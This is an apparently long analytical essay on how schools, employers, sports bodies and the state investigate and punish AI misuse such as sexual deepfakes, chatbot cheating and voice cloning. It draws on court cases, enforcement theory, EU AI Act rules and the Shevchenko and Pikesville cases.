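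EU judges have also limited what a sports body can do after a verdict. In July 2026 they ruled that anti-doping authorities may name offenders online but must justify doing so and cannot do it automatically with every ban, according to *EU court backs naming doped athletes, rejects automatic online shaming* (Hong, 2026). American courts defer more to arbitrators. A New York judge refused to reopen the arbitration that ended Tara Moore's $20 million claim over a four-year ban, Law360 reported in *Tennis Pro Tara Moore Loses Bid To Nix WTA Doping Ban*.

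### What fuller procedure costs

Opponents reply that these safeguards take time and money. A university that spends 1,600 hours on hearings has that much less time to teach. The *Goss* majority agreed when it declined to require even shortened trials for brief suspensions, because it feared they would overwhelm schools and cost more than they saved. In *Mathews* the Court added that, since budgets are limited, protecting people who will probably lose may take resources from those who deserve help.

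Appeals can also outlast the careers they are meant to protect. Verfassungsblog's *The Finish Line of Caster Semenya's Judicial Marathon* points out that her victory came six years and two Olympic Games after she became ineligible. Sports bodies also worry that national courts will rule differently on the same ban. Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and "Effective Judicial Review" in (Sports) Arbitration* warns that the *Seraing* judgment could disrupt the whole system for reviewing arbitration awards.

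Court-like safeguards may also harm victims. A pupil who reports a classmate for making a fake nude of her may have to let him see her statement and the image, and answer questions from his representative. Some victims would rather say nothing. Soublière and Hessert report that athletes who complain of abuse already suffer from distrust and from reporting systems that lack confidentiality. To limit the harm, a panel can put the accused's questions itself, and CAS issued guidelines on hearing vulnerable witnesses in December 2023. If the image is on the accused's phone with a record of when he made it, the victim may not need to give evidence that he made it.

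The strongest objection to court-like safeguards is that staff may avoid a heavy procedure. A lecturer who expects a formal case to take 20 hours may ignore the suspicion, or quietly take marks off, as some instructors at Toronto Metropolitan did. Ignoring it can leave a guilty student unpunished, and quietly taking marks off can deny an innocent one any protection. A defender of safeguards can answer that the *Mathews* factors already allow for this, since they justify a short meeting for a small penalty and a full hearing only for a grave one. That helps only if the institution can tell which penalties are small. A zero on one essay is minor for most students, but it can end the degree of someone whose scholarship depends on their average.

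## The argument for leaving serious cases to public authorities

Fuller hearings would still leave the institution in charge of the case. Many campaigners, prosecutors and regulators want the state to handle the worst kinds of AI misuse instead. They are mostly thinking of sexual deepfakes, but the same reasoning covers impersonation, such as a fraudster cloning a finance director's voice to order a payment.

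A university can choose to overlook an essay written by a chatbot, but it has no right to forgive a student, on a classmate's behalf, for making a pornographic image of her. Mamamia's *I was not yours to expose* (2026) reported that in the first prosecution under Australia's federal deepfake law, the victim told the man who had altered her graduation photo that her face, identity and image "were never yours to take".

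Victims' groups have pressed this case hardest. When England and Wales made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* (2026) called the change a "long-overdue positive step". The coalition had campaigned for it with a survivor known as Jodie. SCMP's *Hong Kong should ban deepfake porn to protect victims* reported that campaigners and lawmakers in Hong Kong called for a similar ban while the Education Bureau left a student's case to his university. Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) reported that a Queensland prosecutor told a court that "what was a trickle is slowly becoming a flood". These people object to discipline by schools and employers only when it is the sole response.

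### The conflict of interest

An institution that finds a member guilty of something serious often exposes its own failings too. Suppose a pupil at a private school has made fake nudes of twelve classmates. If the head calls the police, the local paper may report it, parents may withdraw their children and the twelve families may sue. If the boy's parents quietly move him elsewhere, the school can avoid most of this, but the victims never get a finding and the next school gets no warning. Even an honest head may let this happen, because the lawyer, press officer and governors who advise the head all act for the school and none of them represents the girls.

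Sport offers a well-documented example, though it did not involve AI. USA Gymnastics learned in June 2015 that athletes were accusing its team doctor, Larry Nassar, of sexual abuse. It waited about five weeks before telling the FBI and let him announce that he was retiring. He went on treating patients at Michigan State University until August 2016. But a police force may also neglect a case, even if it has no stake in protecting the accused. The US Justice Department's inspector general found in 2021 that the FBI's Indianapolis office had not treated the allegations with the urgency they required.

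An institution's interest in its reputation can also hurt the accused. Once a case is in the newspapers, the easiest way to protect that reputation may be to expel somebody quickly. The institution therefore has a reason to be lenient while a case is secret and harsh once it is public, whatever the evidence.

Leagues, employers and universities can handle cases in secret, which makes their decisions hard to check. A criminal court usually gives its reasons for a sentence in public, and a conviction can show up in a future employer's background check. The Office for Students now bars English universities from agreements that stop students talking about harassment or sexual misconduct, which suggests that the regulator did not trust universities to avoid such agreements voluntarily.

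### The eSafety Commissioner's case

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a regulator with legal powers over online abuse, brought a case against Anthony Rotondo, whom no school or employer could have disciplined. According to the agreed facts in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025), Rotondo posted 12 deepfakes of six people living in Australia on a pornography website between November 2022 and May 2023. He found a photo of each person online, uploaded it to a page that generated nude images and saved the result.

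In May 2023 the regulator ordered him to take all reasonable steps to remove the images of two of them. He replied that he did not live in Australia and that "the removal notice means nothing to me". He then posted six more images, some of them in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. The regulator sent two fines of A$3,300, which he did not pay.

After he flew to Australia on holiday that October, the Commissioner sued, and the Federal Court of Australia ordered him to remove the material. On 27 October a judge issued a warrant for his arrest because he was likely to leave, according to *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 2)* (2023). Queensland police arrested him the same day on other charges. A week later he gave the regulator his login details, and its staff took the images down. *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)* (2023) records that he also admitted contempt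 for disobeying the court's orders, and he was fined A$25,000.

In September 2025 the court ordered him to pay A$343,500. Justice Longbottom set A$15,000 for each of the first five images and A$18,500 for the sixth. She set A$35,000 for each of the six he posted after the notice, because he was deliberately defying the law. She added A$20,000 for ignoring the notice and another A$20,000 for ignoring a related direction. The Commissioner had asked for at least A$400,000.

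A university could have done almost none of this. The court could add contempt to the original wrong and have him arrested. But public enforcement does not always mean a criminal trial. The Commissioner sued for a civil penalty, so she had to prove her case only on the balance of probabilities, the standard a disciplinary panel also uses, though the court took the gravity of the allegations into account.

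The case also shows how much the state's power depended on luck. While Rotondo was in the Philippines he ignored every notice, and the first two images stayed online for almost a year. The judge accepted that the images would probably never have come down without Rotondo's cooperation, which he offered only after his arrest. He also said he had no money to pay a penalty. eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* says the judgment "sends a strong message about the consequences". Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who gave expert evidence, similarly argues in *Prof McGlynn's Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia* (2025) that civil penalties can deter other people. That may be right, but deterrence would depend on potential offenders hearing about the case and expecting regulators to catch them too.

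Schools had a direct interest in the case of a man who emailed fake nudes of current and former pupils to the office of a Brisbane private school. In 2026 a jury convicted him of 17 offences, including stalking and distributing child exploitation material. He received two years in prison, which he had already served while awaiting trial.

Authorities can also go after the websites and tools. Cole (2026) reported in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* that Manhattan's district attorney seized 12 deepfake sites showing 1,200 people. eSafety has formally warned a British company whose two "nudify" sites drew about 100,000 Australian visitors a month and were used to make images of school pupils. eSafety says it secured the removal of more than 85% of the image-based abuse it handled in the previous financial year.

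Police forensics can also correct a victim's mistaken suspicion. *Woman Thought Abusive Ex Was Behind AI Deepfakes* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that a British woman blamed her abusive former partner after she received threatening packages and found AI-made intimate images of herself online. DNA evidence led to a childhood friend she had been confiding in. A panel with only her account and the former partner's record might have found against the wrong man.

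### What the criminal law covers

The state can prosecute only what the law forbids, and countries' laws differ most on people who make a sexual deepfake but don't share it. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares the laws on images of adults. The table gives the maximum prison terms listed in the briefing.

| Place | Making an image and keeping it | Sharing it |
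|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Crime since February 2026, tried only in magistrates' courts | Crime |
| South Korea | Up to 7 years; up to 3 for possessing or watching | Crime |
| Victoria (Australia) | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 years |
| Netherlands | Up to 1 year | Up to 2 years |
| Australia (federal law) | Not covered | Up to 6 years, or 7 if the sharer also made it |
| Canada | Not covered | Up to 10 years |
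| Republic of Ireland | Not covered | Up to 7 years, if the person meant to cause harm or was reckless about it |

In England and Wales, prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally made a fake intimate image without the depicted person's consent and without reasonably believing there was consent. They do not have to prove a motive. Asking someone else to make the image is also an offence. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, says Scotland and Northern Ireland have no equivalent yet, though both governments are considering one. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act also makes it a crime to supply AI tools for creating fake nudes, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the new offences.

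Australia's federal offence for sexual deepfakes applies only once someone transmits the image, though Victoria, New South Wales and South Australia also criminalise creating one. The US Take It Down Act likewise covers publishing and threats to publish, and EU countries have until June 2027 to criminalise sharing.

If a college in Dublin finds fake nudes of students on a classmate's laptop, and he has shown them to nobody, the police would have no sharing to prosecute under the Irish offence in the table. If the college leaves the case to them, he may face no consequences. The argument for public enforcement is therefore much stronger in London than in Dublin, at least until the law changes.

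### How often the police bring charges

*Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, by Fflur Jones of the domestic abuse charity Refuge, gives the best recent figures for England and Wales. Refuge asked all 43 police forces for data, and 25 gave full details of outcomes. Those forces recorded 21,905 intimate image offences between July 2021 and February 2026, and 1,047 of them, or 4.8%, led to a charge or summons. Recorded offences rose by 27% between the year to June 2022 and the year to June 2025, while charges fell from 236 to 233, so the charge rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%.

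These figures cover real images as well as fake ones, and they don't include data from London's Metropolitan Police. A separate count of deepfakes is hard to find. When an MP asked how many reports of sexual deepfakes the police had recorded, the minister Sarah Jones, in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026), pointed to statistics on threats to share intimate images.

The charge rate is low, but most crime in England and Wales also goes unpunished. *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (Home Office, 2026) reports that 7.3% of all crimes with a victim recorded in the year to March 2026 had led to a charge by the end of that year, as had 5.0% of residential burglaries. The low rate for burglary is not usually treated as a reason for employers to deal with burglars. Refuge's answer to the low rate is better policing, including mandatory training for police and prosecutors. Police forces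 seem to have room to improve, since Cheshire charged 10.4% of its cases and Dyfed-Powys charged one out of 112.

The reasons cases fail are a bigger problem for the argument. In 56% of the cases police had identified a suspect and charged nobody, and in more than half of those the victim had withdrawn or could not continue. Some women told Refuge that officers blamed them for having shared pictures. Others feared that several officers would look at the images. The state's main advantage over a university is that it can seize a phone, but Refuge's staff report that police are often slow to do so and sometimes invite the suspect to a voluntary interview first, which gives him time to delete everything.

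Becker's calculation can combine the 4.8% charge rate with the earlier example's criminal penalty of 100 units and institutional penalty of 10. Even if every charge led to a conviction, a person reported to the police would face an expected penalty of 0.048 × 100 = 4.8 units. An institution would have to punish 48% of the people reported to it to match that. It might manage this when a pupil has sent the image from his own account, but not when nobody knows who made it.

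### Time, age and exam cheating

Public enforcement is slow. The median time to charge a sexual offence in England and Wales was 284 days in the year to March 2026, whereas Oxford aims to complete a whole case in 90 days. The eSafety Commissioner's case took 23 months from filing to penalty. During such delays, a victim may have to share a classroom or office with the accused, and only the institution can move one of them.

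Many offenders are young. The man in the Adelaide graduation photo case was 18 when he made the images and a law student by the time he was sentenced. The Queenslander's *'Degrading': deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the judge sentenced him to two years and three months in prison but suspended the sentence, partly because of his youth, guilty plea and mental health. His last offence was 20 months earlier, in February 2025. He still has a criminal record, and the court made him give up his phone and laptop and pay the victim's medical costs.

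Younger pupils are a harder problem. A 14-year-old in England who makes a fake nude of a classmate may be committing a child sexual abuse image offence, which is far more serious than the new offence involving adults. Police can record the crime and take no further action if they judge that to be in the public interest. That will often be the humane decision, but it leaves the school to deal with the pupil.

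The argument for public authorities does not apply to most AI misuse. Even governments that take exam cheating seriously tend to spare candidates criminal punishment. India's Public Examinations (Prevention of Unfair Means) Act 2024 makes organising cheating punishable by prison but leaves candidates to the examining bodies. The number of AI cheating cases that British universities confirmed in 2023-24 alone was more than six times the number of intimate image charges that the 25 police forces brought in nearly five years.

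## The argument for dividing enforcement between institutions and the state

People who favour layered governance would divide enforcement between institutions and the state because few prosecutors would want a case about a chatbot essay and no university can arrest anyone. They would leave most misuse to institutions and move a case to a stronger body when an institution fails or lacks the power to act. They would also use legislation to control how institutions investigate and punish.

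### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known model comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite discussed the regulation of companies such as coal mines and nursing homes. They drew enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries persuasion, and most cases end there. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it permanently. These steps were an example, and Ayres and Braithwaite expected other industries to need different ones.

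The regulator moves up a step when a lower one fails and comes back down when the company complies. Part of the reasoning comes from game theory, which the political scientist John Scholz had applied to regulation. Suppose a company and its regulator each earn 3 points in a year when the company complies and the regulator trusts it. If the company cheats a trusting regulator, the company earns 5 points and the regulator earns none. If the company cheats and the regulator punishes it, each earns 1. When the regulator begins with trust and then copies whatever the company did the year before, a company that always complies earns 30 points over ten years. A company that always cheats earns 5 points in the first year and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14.

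Braithwaite's fieldwork supplied another reason for starting with persuasion. Many of the managers he interviewed cared about obeying the law and about their reputations, and some nursing homes made costly improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted. Punishing such people first can turn them against the regulator. But if a regulator only persuades, companies that weigh the profit from breaking the law against the likely penalty will take advantage of it.

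The pyramid needs several steps because a regulator whose only sanction is drastic can seldom use it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible except for extraordinary offences. A university that could only expel people would face the same problem with a student who let a chatbot write one paragraph.

Their evidence that a severe final penalty makes the milder steps work is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian regulators found that some had enormous powers, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks, but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether these agencies got better results. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* cites later supporting research, including a 2016 systematic review of how to deter corporate crime. But companies deal with the same regulator for years, while a student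 who cheats in the final term has no future dealings with the university to worry about.

### An auditor's case, step by step

This case and the rules of the country where it happens are invented. An auditor pastes a client's draft accounts into a public chatbot to get a summary. Her firm's network log records the upload. She admits it at once and deletes the conversation, and the firm tells the client, gives her a written warning and sends her on a course.

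Three months later she uploads another client's files. She has ignored a clear warning, so the firm moves from persuasion to a penalty and fines her £5,000.

She then switches to her own phone, which the firm does not monitor. A colleague sees her photographing a client's contracts and reports her. She denies it and resigns before the firm can interview her. The firm can no longer dismiss her, and her denial raises a question about her honesty that matters to any future employer. The firm reports her to her professional body, which can discipline her wherever she works. The body fines her £10,000 and orders her to hand over her phone records.

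She refuses and goes on signing audits. The professional body can expel her, but in this country only the licensing regulator can stop her from auditing. Because investors are at risk, the case goes to the regulator, which suspends her licence. The regulator then uses powers the professional body lacks to obtain the records, and discovers that she sold shares in one client shortly before bad results came out. That may be a crime, so the regulator sends the file to a prosecutor, who can ask a court for a search warrant and, eventually, a prison sentence.

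Only the first move, from warning to fine, follows the original theory closely. The later moves happened because the body in charge lacked a power it needed, or because new facts made the conduct worse. Ayres and Braithwaite also rank prosecution as less severe than loss of licence. That makes sense for a company, which can survive a conviction but not closure, though an individual would usually fear prison more.

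Enforcers should normally follow this order, but some cases should start near the top. If the auditor had sold the files on her first day, a warning would have been clearly inadequate. In *Really responsive regulation*, a critique of the pyramid, Baldwin and Black (2008) argue that gradual escalation is also a poor fit where a single failure could be catastrophic.

The firm could confidently move up the enforcement pyramid because its log recorded each upload. A university that relies on an AI detector can't be as sure that a student has offended twice, or at all. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest essays and each student submits eight a year. If the errors are independent, the detector will flag about 6% of honest students at least twice, and a panel might treat them as repeat offenders. The true figure could be higher, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing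 once will probably do so again. An innocent student who denies the charge may also look uncooperative, which would move the case further up the pyramid.

### Many centres of authority

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, offers a different defence of divided enforcement. She called systems with many formally independent decision-makers "polycentric". Reformers in the 1970s wanted to merge the many small police departments of American cities into a few large ones. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) recalls that she and her colleagues studied 80 metropolitan areas and found that departments rarely duplicated one another's services and that areas with many departments were no less efficient.

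She also studied farmers and villagers who managed irrigation systems and forests themselves, sometimes better than governments did. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions* lists the features that the lasting arrangements shared. Penalties rose with the seriousness of the offence, much as they do in a pyramid. Most people affected by the rules could help change them, and monitors were users or accountable to users.

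Universities and employers often fail on the last two points. Students rarely vote on the misconduct code, and the company that sells the detector does not answer to them. Ostrom's police findings also apply only partly here, because her departments mostly served separate areas, whereas a university and a police force can both pursue the same student over the same deepfake.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, proposed a more deliberate division of labour in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, either companies or charities. Organisations that build or use AI would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulators could compete on price and convenience, but the government would require all of them to achieve its outcomes.

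The proposal could extend to student discipline, though it was not designed for it. A government might license three firms to investigate AI misuse at universities and require each to clear at least 99 of every 100 innocent students. It could test the firms with essays whose authorship it knows. Without such tests, universities might choose whichever firm upheld the most accusations, or the fewest, and the other firms would have to do the same. In a later version of the argument, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark concede that the model will not work in all circumstances. They also report that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called in 2024 for a similar market of AI testing companies.

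### Statutes that govern the enforcers

Ayres and Braithwaite suggested another arrangement, enforced self-regulation. A company writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and the state steps in if the company fails to enforce them. KPMG Australia wrote its own rules on AI in training tests, but apparently no public authority had approved them or would step in if the company failed to enforce them.

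A statute can also regulate the tools an institution uses. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classes some systems as high-risk, including those intended to detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An institution may use these systems, but their makers must manage risks, test accuracy and keep technical records, and the institution must appoint competent people to oversee them.

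The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that adding a person to the process does not stop a system from being high-risk. A webcam system that flags suspicious eye movements in an exam would remain high-risk even if a lecturer reviewed every flag. The draft would exempt software that only checks a candidate's identity and leaves any sanction to a human invigilator. On employment, DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the test is whether the system materially influences the decision, even if a manager formally makes it. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), notes an exception for monitoring that other laws require, such as logging transactions under market abuse rules.

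The Act's high-risk category for monitoring students refers to behaviour "during tests", so it is unclear whether that category covers a detector that scans take-home essays. A chess federation that screens amateur players for engine use is neither a school nor an employer, so the high-risk duties probably don't apply to it. They may apply to a football league that uses AI to monitor its professional players.

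Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2026, but its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard only in October 2026.

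| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| Duty to support staff's understanding of AI | February 2025, in a softer form since July 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for making sexual deepfakes of real people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for new exam and worker monitoring systems | 2 December 2027 |
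| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A private college that buys exam software before December 2027 may never have to meet the high-risk duties for it, because older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies of the same model sold after that date. The Act's new ban on sexual deepfakes applies to suppliers and to people who use AI professionally, but not to anyone acting in a purely personal capacity, so a pupil who makes a fake nude at home is still a matter for the school and the criminal law.

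The Act also does not cover every monitoring tool. A plain log of the websites staff visit, like the one that caught the invented auditor, is probably not an AI system, though data protection law still applies to it.

### Limits on monitoring and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to have a lawful reason for monitoring, to tell staff about it and to collect no more than it needs. The European Court of Human Rights set similar limits in *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), where an employer had recorded a worker's private messages on an account meant for customers. The Court held that the national courts should have asked whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring went and whether something less intrusive would have been enough. A firm that warns its auditors and records only uploads of client files is therefore on much safer legal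 ground than one that records every keystroke.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing when the effects are legal or similarly serious, unless, for example, the law authorises the decision or the person explicitly consents. Expulsion would surely qualify. In 2023 the EU's top court ruled that a German credit agency, SCHUFA, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. By that reasoning, a university that convicts nearly everyone with a detector score above 90% could breach Article 22 even if a member of staff signs each letter.

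Britain loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there can now make most such decisions automatically if they tell the person, let them respond and offer a human review. Australia has no general AI statute, but McQuillen, Wells and Potter (2025), in *AI in academic investigations*, point out that state privacy laws, discrimination law and the duty of procedural fairness already bind its universities. They advise universities to tell accused students how investigators used AI and to let them challenge the AI's output.

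### Gaps, double punishment and blurred responsibility

Critics of divided enforcement say that each enforcer may wait for another to act, as Australia's corporate regulator waited for the professional body in the KPMG case. A college that pauses its own inquiry when it calls the police may also wait most of a year for a charge.

Supporters answer that the law can set deadlines. Under the 2026 changes to the AI Act, a national authority can ask the EU's AI Office to act on a system that only the Office may supervise. The Office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. A similar rule could require a professional body to accept or refuse a case within a month and keep the employer responsible for the case until the body decides.

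Double punishment is a harder problem. If the licensing regulator had also fined the invented auditor £20,000, she would have owed £35,000, though each body might have thought its own fine sufficient. The legal rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence usually covers only criminal penalties, so it would not have protected her. Each body could instead deduct what she had already paid. If £20,000 was the right total, the professional body would add £5,000 to the firm's fine and the regulator another £10,000. Similarly, the 2026 changes direct authorities to take account of fines already imposed on a company for the same conduct. Supporters can also argue that the penalties serve different purposes, because suspending a licence protects investors and a conviction condemns a crime.

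It becomes unclear who is responsible when one body can say that another was handling the case, as USA Gymnastics could after it reported its team doctor to the FBI. The obvious remedy is a rule that an institution must still protect people after it refers a case. A school that reports a fake nude to the police, for example, would still have to keep the pupil who made it away from the pupil it depicts.

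Braithwaite (2005) admits in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* that the pyramid needs severe sanctions at the top and that these are expensive. He suggests that poorer countries bring in other organisations when the state is too weak to escalate alone. Britain may need something similar for intimate image abuse, given how rarely the police bring charges.

Someone must also decide when a step has failed, and that is often the body with the most to lose from publicity. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that practitioners like the pyramid partly because it endorses their professional autonomy. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that a regulator would grow too close to the companies it dealt with, and wanted public interest groups to take part as a check. In the auditor's case, the client whose accounts she uploaded could have the right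 to see the firm's findings and take the matter directly to the professional body. Such a right would be harder to design for essay cheating, because the people wronged are mostly other students who never learn that it happened.

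## Can an institution find out who did it?

All four views assume that somebody can establish who misused the AI, and how hard that is depends on the kind of misuse. A lecturer with a suspicious essay already knows whose essay it is and has to find out whether a chatbot wrote it. A head teacher who sees a fake nude of a pupil may know that AI made it but not who used the AI. The lecturer can start by questioning one student, while the head may have to consider a thousand pupils and anyone outside the school with internet access.

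### Means of investigation

| Means | What it can prove | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network and device logs | An account used a particular tool at a particular time | Who was using the account, and what happened on private phones |
| Draft history | How a text grew, and whether large parts arrived at once | Where the text came from |
| Interviews | Contradictions in someone's story, or an admission | Facts that two people dispute |
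| Oral exams | Whether a student understands the work | Who wrote it |
| Physical searches | A forbidden device was on a person or close by | What anyone did with it |
| Informants | Where to look, and sometimes whom to suspect | Whether the informant is right |
| Hired forensic experts | A recording or image is probably fake | Who made it |
| Duty to cooperate | A member refused to answer or to hand something over | Whether the member did what others suspect |

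Logs identify a user most reliably when each person has their own login and works on the institution's systems, as at KPMG Australia. If pupils share a classroom computer, its logs may leave thirty possible users, and the school has no record of what a pupil does on their own phone using mobile data.

Word processors such as Google Docs keep earlier versions of a file with the times of the changes. If a 2,000-word essay grew over nine evenings, with sentences abandoned and paragraphs reordered, the student very probably wrote it. If 1,800 words appeared in one second, the student pasted them, though perhaps from notes in another program. A cheat can also avoid a paste by retyping a chatbot's answer. Draft history is therefore better for clearing students than for proving that they cheated, though an honest student who wrote on paper has none to show.

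An oral exam tests understanding, which is only a rough guide to authorship. A student who spent an evening studying a chatbot's essay may answer well, and an anxious student may struggle to explain an essay they wrote themselves three months ago.

Interviews can fail even when there are many witnesses, which few AI cases will have. In 2020 Australia's National Rugby League investigated alleged racial abuse during a match between the Gold Coast Titans and the Newcastle Knights. Its Integrity Unit took statements from the players involved, others nearby, match officials and club staff, and reviewed the broadcast footage and audio. The two players still disagreed about what had happened, and according to Newcastle Knights (2020) the league could not settle the facts and sent them both to conciliation.

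Informants are more useful against deepfakes than against essay cheating, because people who make fake images often show them to someone, while a student using a chatbot alone has no witnesses. ABC's *Police investigating reports of explicit deepfake images of girls from Sydney school* (2025) reports that a male pupil who had received fake images told his school, and parents then went to the police.

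Sports bodies punish members who break the duty to cooperate. Zero Tackle, a rugby league news site, reported that the NRL suspended a player agent, Nash Dawson, for nine months and fined him A$15,000. The league accused him of involvement in a confrontation after a schools championship and of not cooperating with the Integrity Unit. An employer can also require its staff to cooperate, but they can resign.

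### Kirill Shevchenko's phone

Kirill Shevchenko, a Ukrainian-born chess grandmaster who plays for Romania, was in the world's top 100 when he played in the Spanish Team Championship in Melilla in October 2024. *Kirill Shevchenko Receives 3-Year Ban For Cheating Incident, Admits to Hiding Phone* (TarjeiJS, 2025), a Chess.com article, reports that his first-round opponent, Bassem Amin, raised concerns about him privately. His second-round opponent, Francisco Vallejo Pons, complained to the arbiter that Shevchenko was spending too long away from the board.

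The arbiters searched and found a locked phone in a toilet next to the playing hall. A handwritten note with it told people not to touch the phone and claimed it had been left for a guest to answer at night. A cleaner had handed in another phone from the same place the day before. The organisers expelled Shevchenko from the tournament. A week later, the International Chess Federation (FIDE) suspended him for 75 days while it investigated, and it later extended the suspension.

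Shevchenko first denied doing anything wrong, then emailed FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission to admit, "with the deepest regret", that he had used a phone during the game against Vallejo. He said he had opened Lichess, a free chess site that offers computer analysis, but had not "effectively" cheated and had not influenced any result. A statistical analysis of his moves found nothing unusual.

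In March 2025 a panel of the commission decided that he had hidden the phone and attempted to cheat, but it was not "comfortably satisfied" that he had actually cheated. Many sports bodies use this standard of proof, which is stricter than the balance of probabilities but looser than the criminal standard. The panel could still find him guilty because FIDE's rule covers attempts. It banned him worldwide for three years, with one year suspended, and let him keep his grandmaster title. It gave weight to his admission, his clean record and video evidence that he had received death threats.

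Both sides appealed. Shevchenko asked for a 12-month ban and 10,500 Swiss francs towards his legal fees. FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which had brought the case, wanted his title removed as a deterrent. TarjeiJS, in *FIDE Strips Shevchenko Of GM Title, Upholds 3-Year Ban In Cheating Case*, reports the commission's argument that having a device and using it as a source of information during a game was enough for the full offence. In August 2025 the appeal panel agreed that the distinction between attempted and completed cheating did not matter, given his clear confession. It unanimously revoked the title, citing earlier cases in which players caught with phones had lost theirs. The panel left the length of the ban unchanged (FIDE, 2025), so it ended on 18 October 2026, and the suspended year can still be imposed until October 2027.

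FIDE never established what Shevchenko read on the phone, and its rule did not require it to. Other institutions can also forbid things they can observe. A university that bans phones from the exam hall does not have to show that a student read anything on one. For a take-home essay, it could require students to keep their drafts and penalise those who can't produce any, though that would also punish honest students who are badly organised.

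The case would have been harder to prove without the confession. A locked phone in a toilet could belong to anyone, and FIDE had no legal power to make a phone company identify the owner. The commission might still have convicted him on his opponents' accounts of his absences and the handwriting of the note. But another player might now conclude that confessing does little good, since the appeal panel used his confession to justify a harsher penalty.

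Refusing to cooperate may also be the better choice for a guilty player. TarjeiJS mentions that the Belgian player Stefan Docx received a one-year ban for refusing a body scan at an event in Spain. Shevchenko had to sit out two years and lost his title. Unless the penalty for refusing is about as severe as the penalty for cheating, a player with a phone in their pocket has a reason to refuse the scan.

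### The cloned voice at Pikesville High School

After a deepfake of Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, Maryland, the school system removed him from his post within a day or so. Police took more than three months to arrest the man who made it, the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. In December 2023 Eiswert had begun investigating Darien over $1,916 paid to a coach who never did the job. According to Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* (2024), Eiswert had also told Darien that the school might not renew his contract.

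On 17 January 2024 two teachers received an email with a recording in which a voice like Eiswert's made racist and antisemitic remarks. About half an hour later the clip was on social media, according to the prosecutors' account reported in *'Life will never be the same'* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025). One Instagram account that shared it had 261,000 followers. Eiswert told detectives the same day that AI had made the clip and that he thought Darien was responsible, and he was right on both points.

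The school system put Eiswert on leave immediately. WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system over AI scandal* reports that the superintendent called the comments "deeply disturbing" but added that the system had not yet verified the recording. Angry callers overwhelmed the school, Eiswert received threats, and police guarded his house.

The school system had one useful piece of evidence in its network records. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Darien had used the school's network in December and January to look up AI language programs. He could have used those programs to learn how to fake a recording, but the searches did not show that he had made one. If 20 of a school's 100 staff had opened a chatbot that winter, the network records would cut the list of suspects from 100 to 20. Darien's quarrel with Eiswert would shorten the list much further, but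 the two facts together are still far from proof.

Police, not the school system, asked experts to examine the clip. *An athletic director used AI to fake a high school principal’s racist tirade* (Finley, 2024) reports that a professor at the University of Colorado Denver found traces of AI-generated content and concluded that someone had added background noise afterwards to make it sound real. A second professor, at the University of California, Berkeley, found that someone had spliced several recordings together. An employer could have hired the same experts within days. Their findings would have cleared Eiswert, or at least cast serious doubt on the clip, but would not have identified who made it.

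Police linked Darien to the Gmail account that had sent the recording. They also got a warrant for his phone, but could not unlock it for nine months. Segelbaum and Griffin report that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", paid for a subscription to a cloning website and uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023. This was by far the strongest evidence in the case, and an employer has no power to search an employee's private phone. Investigators also found evidence of far worse crimes on his phones and online accounts, and a federal court has since sentenced him to 20 years in prison for sexually exploiting boys, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).

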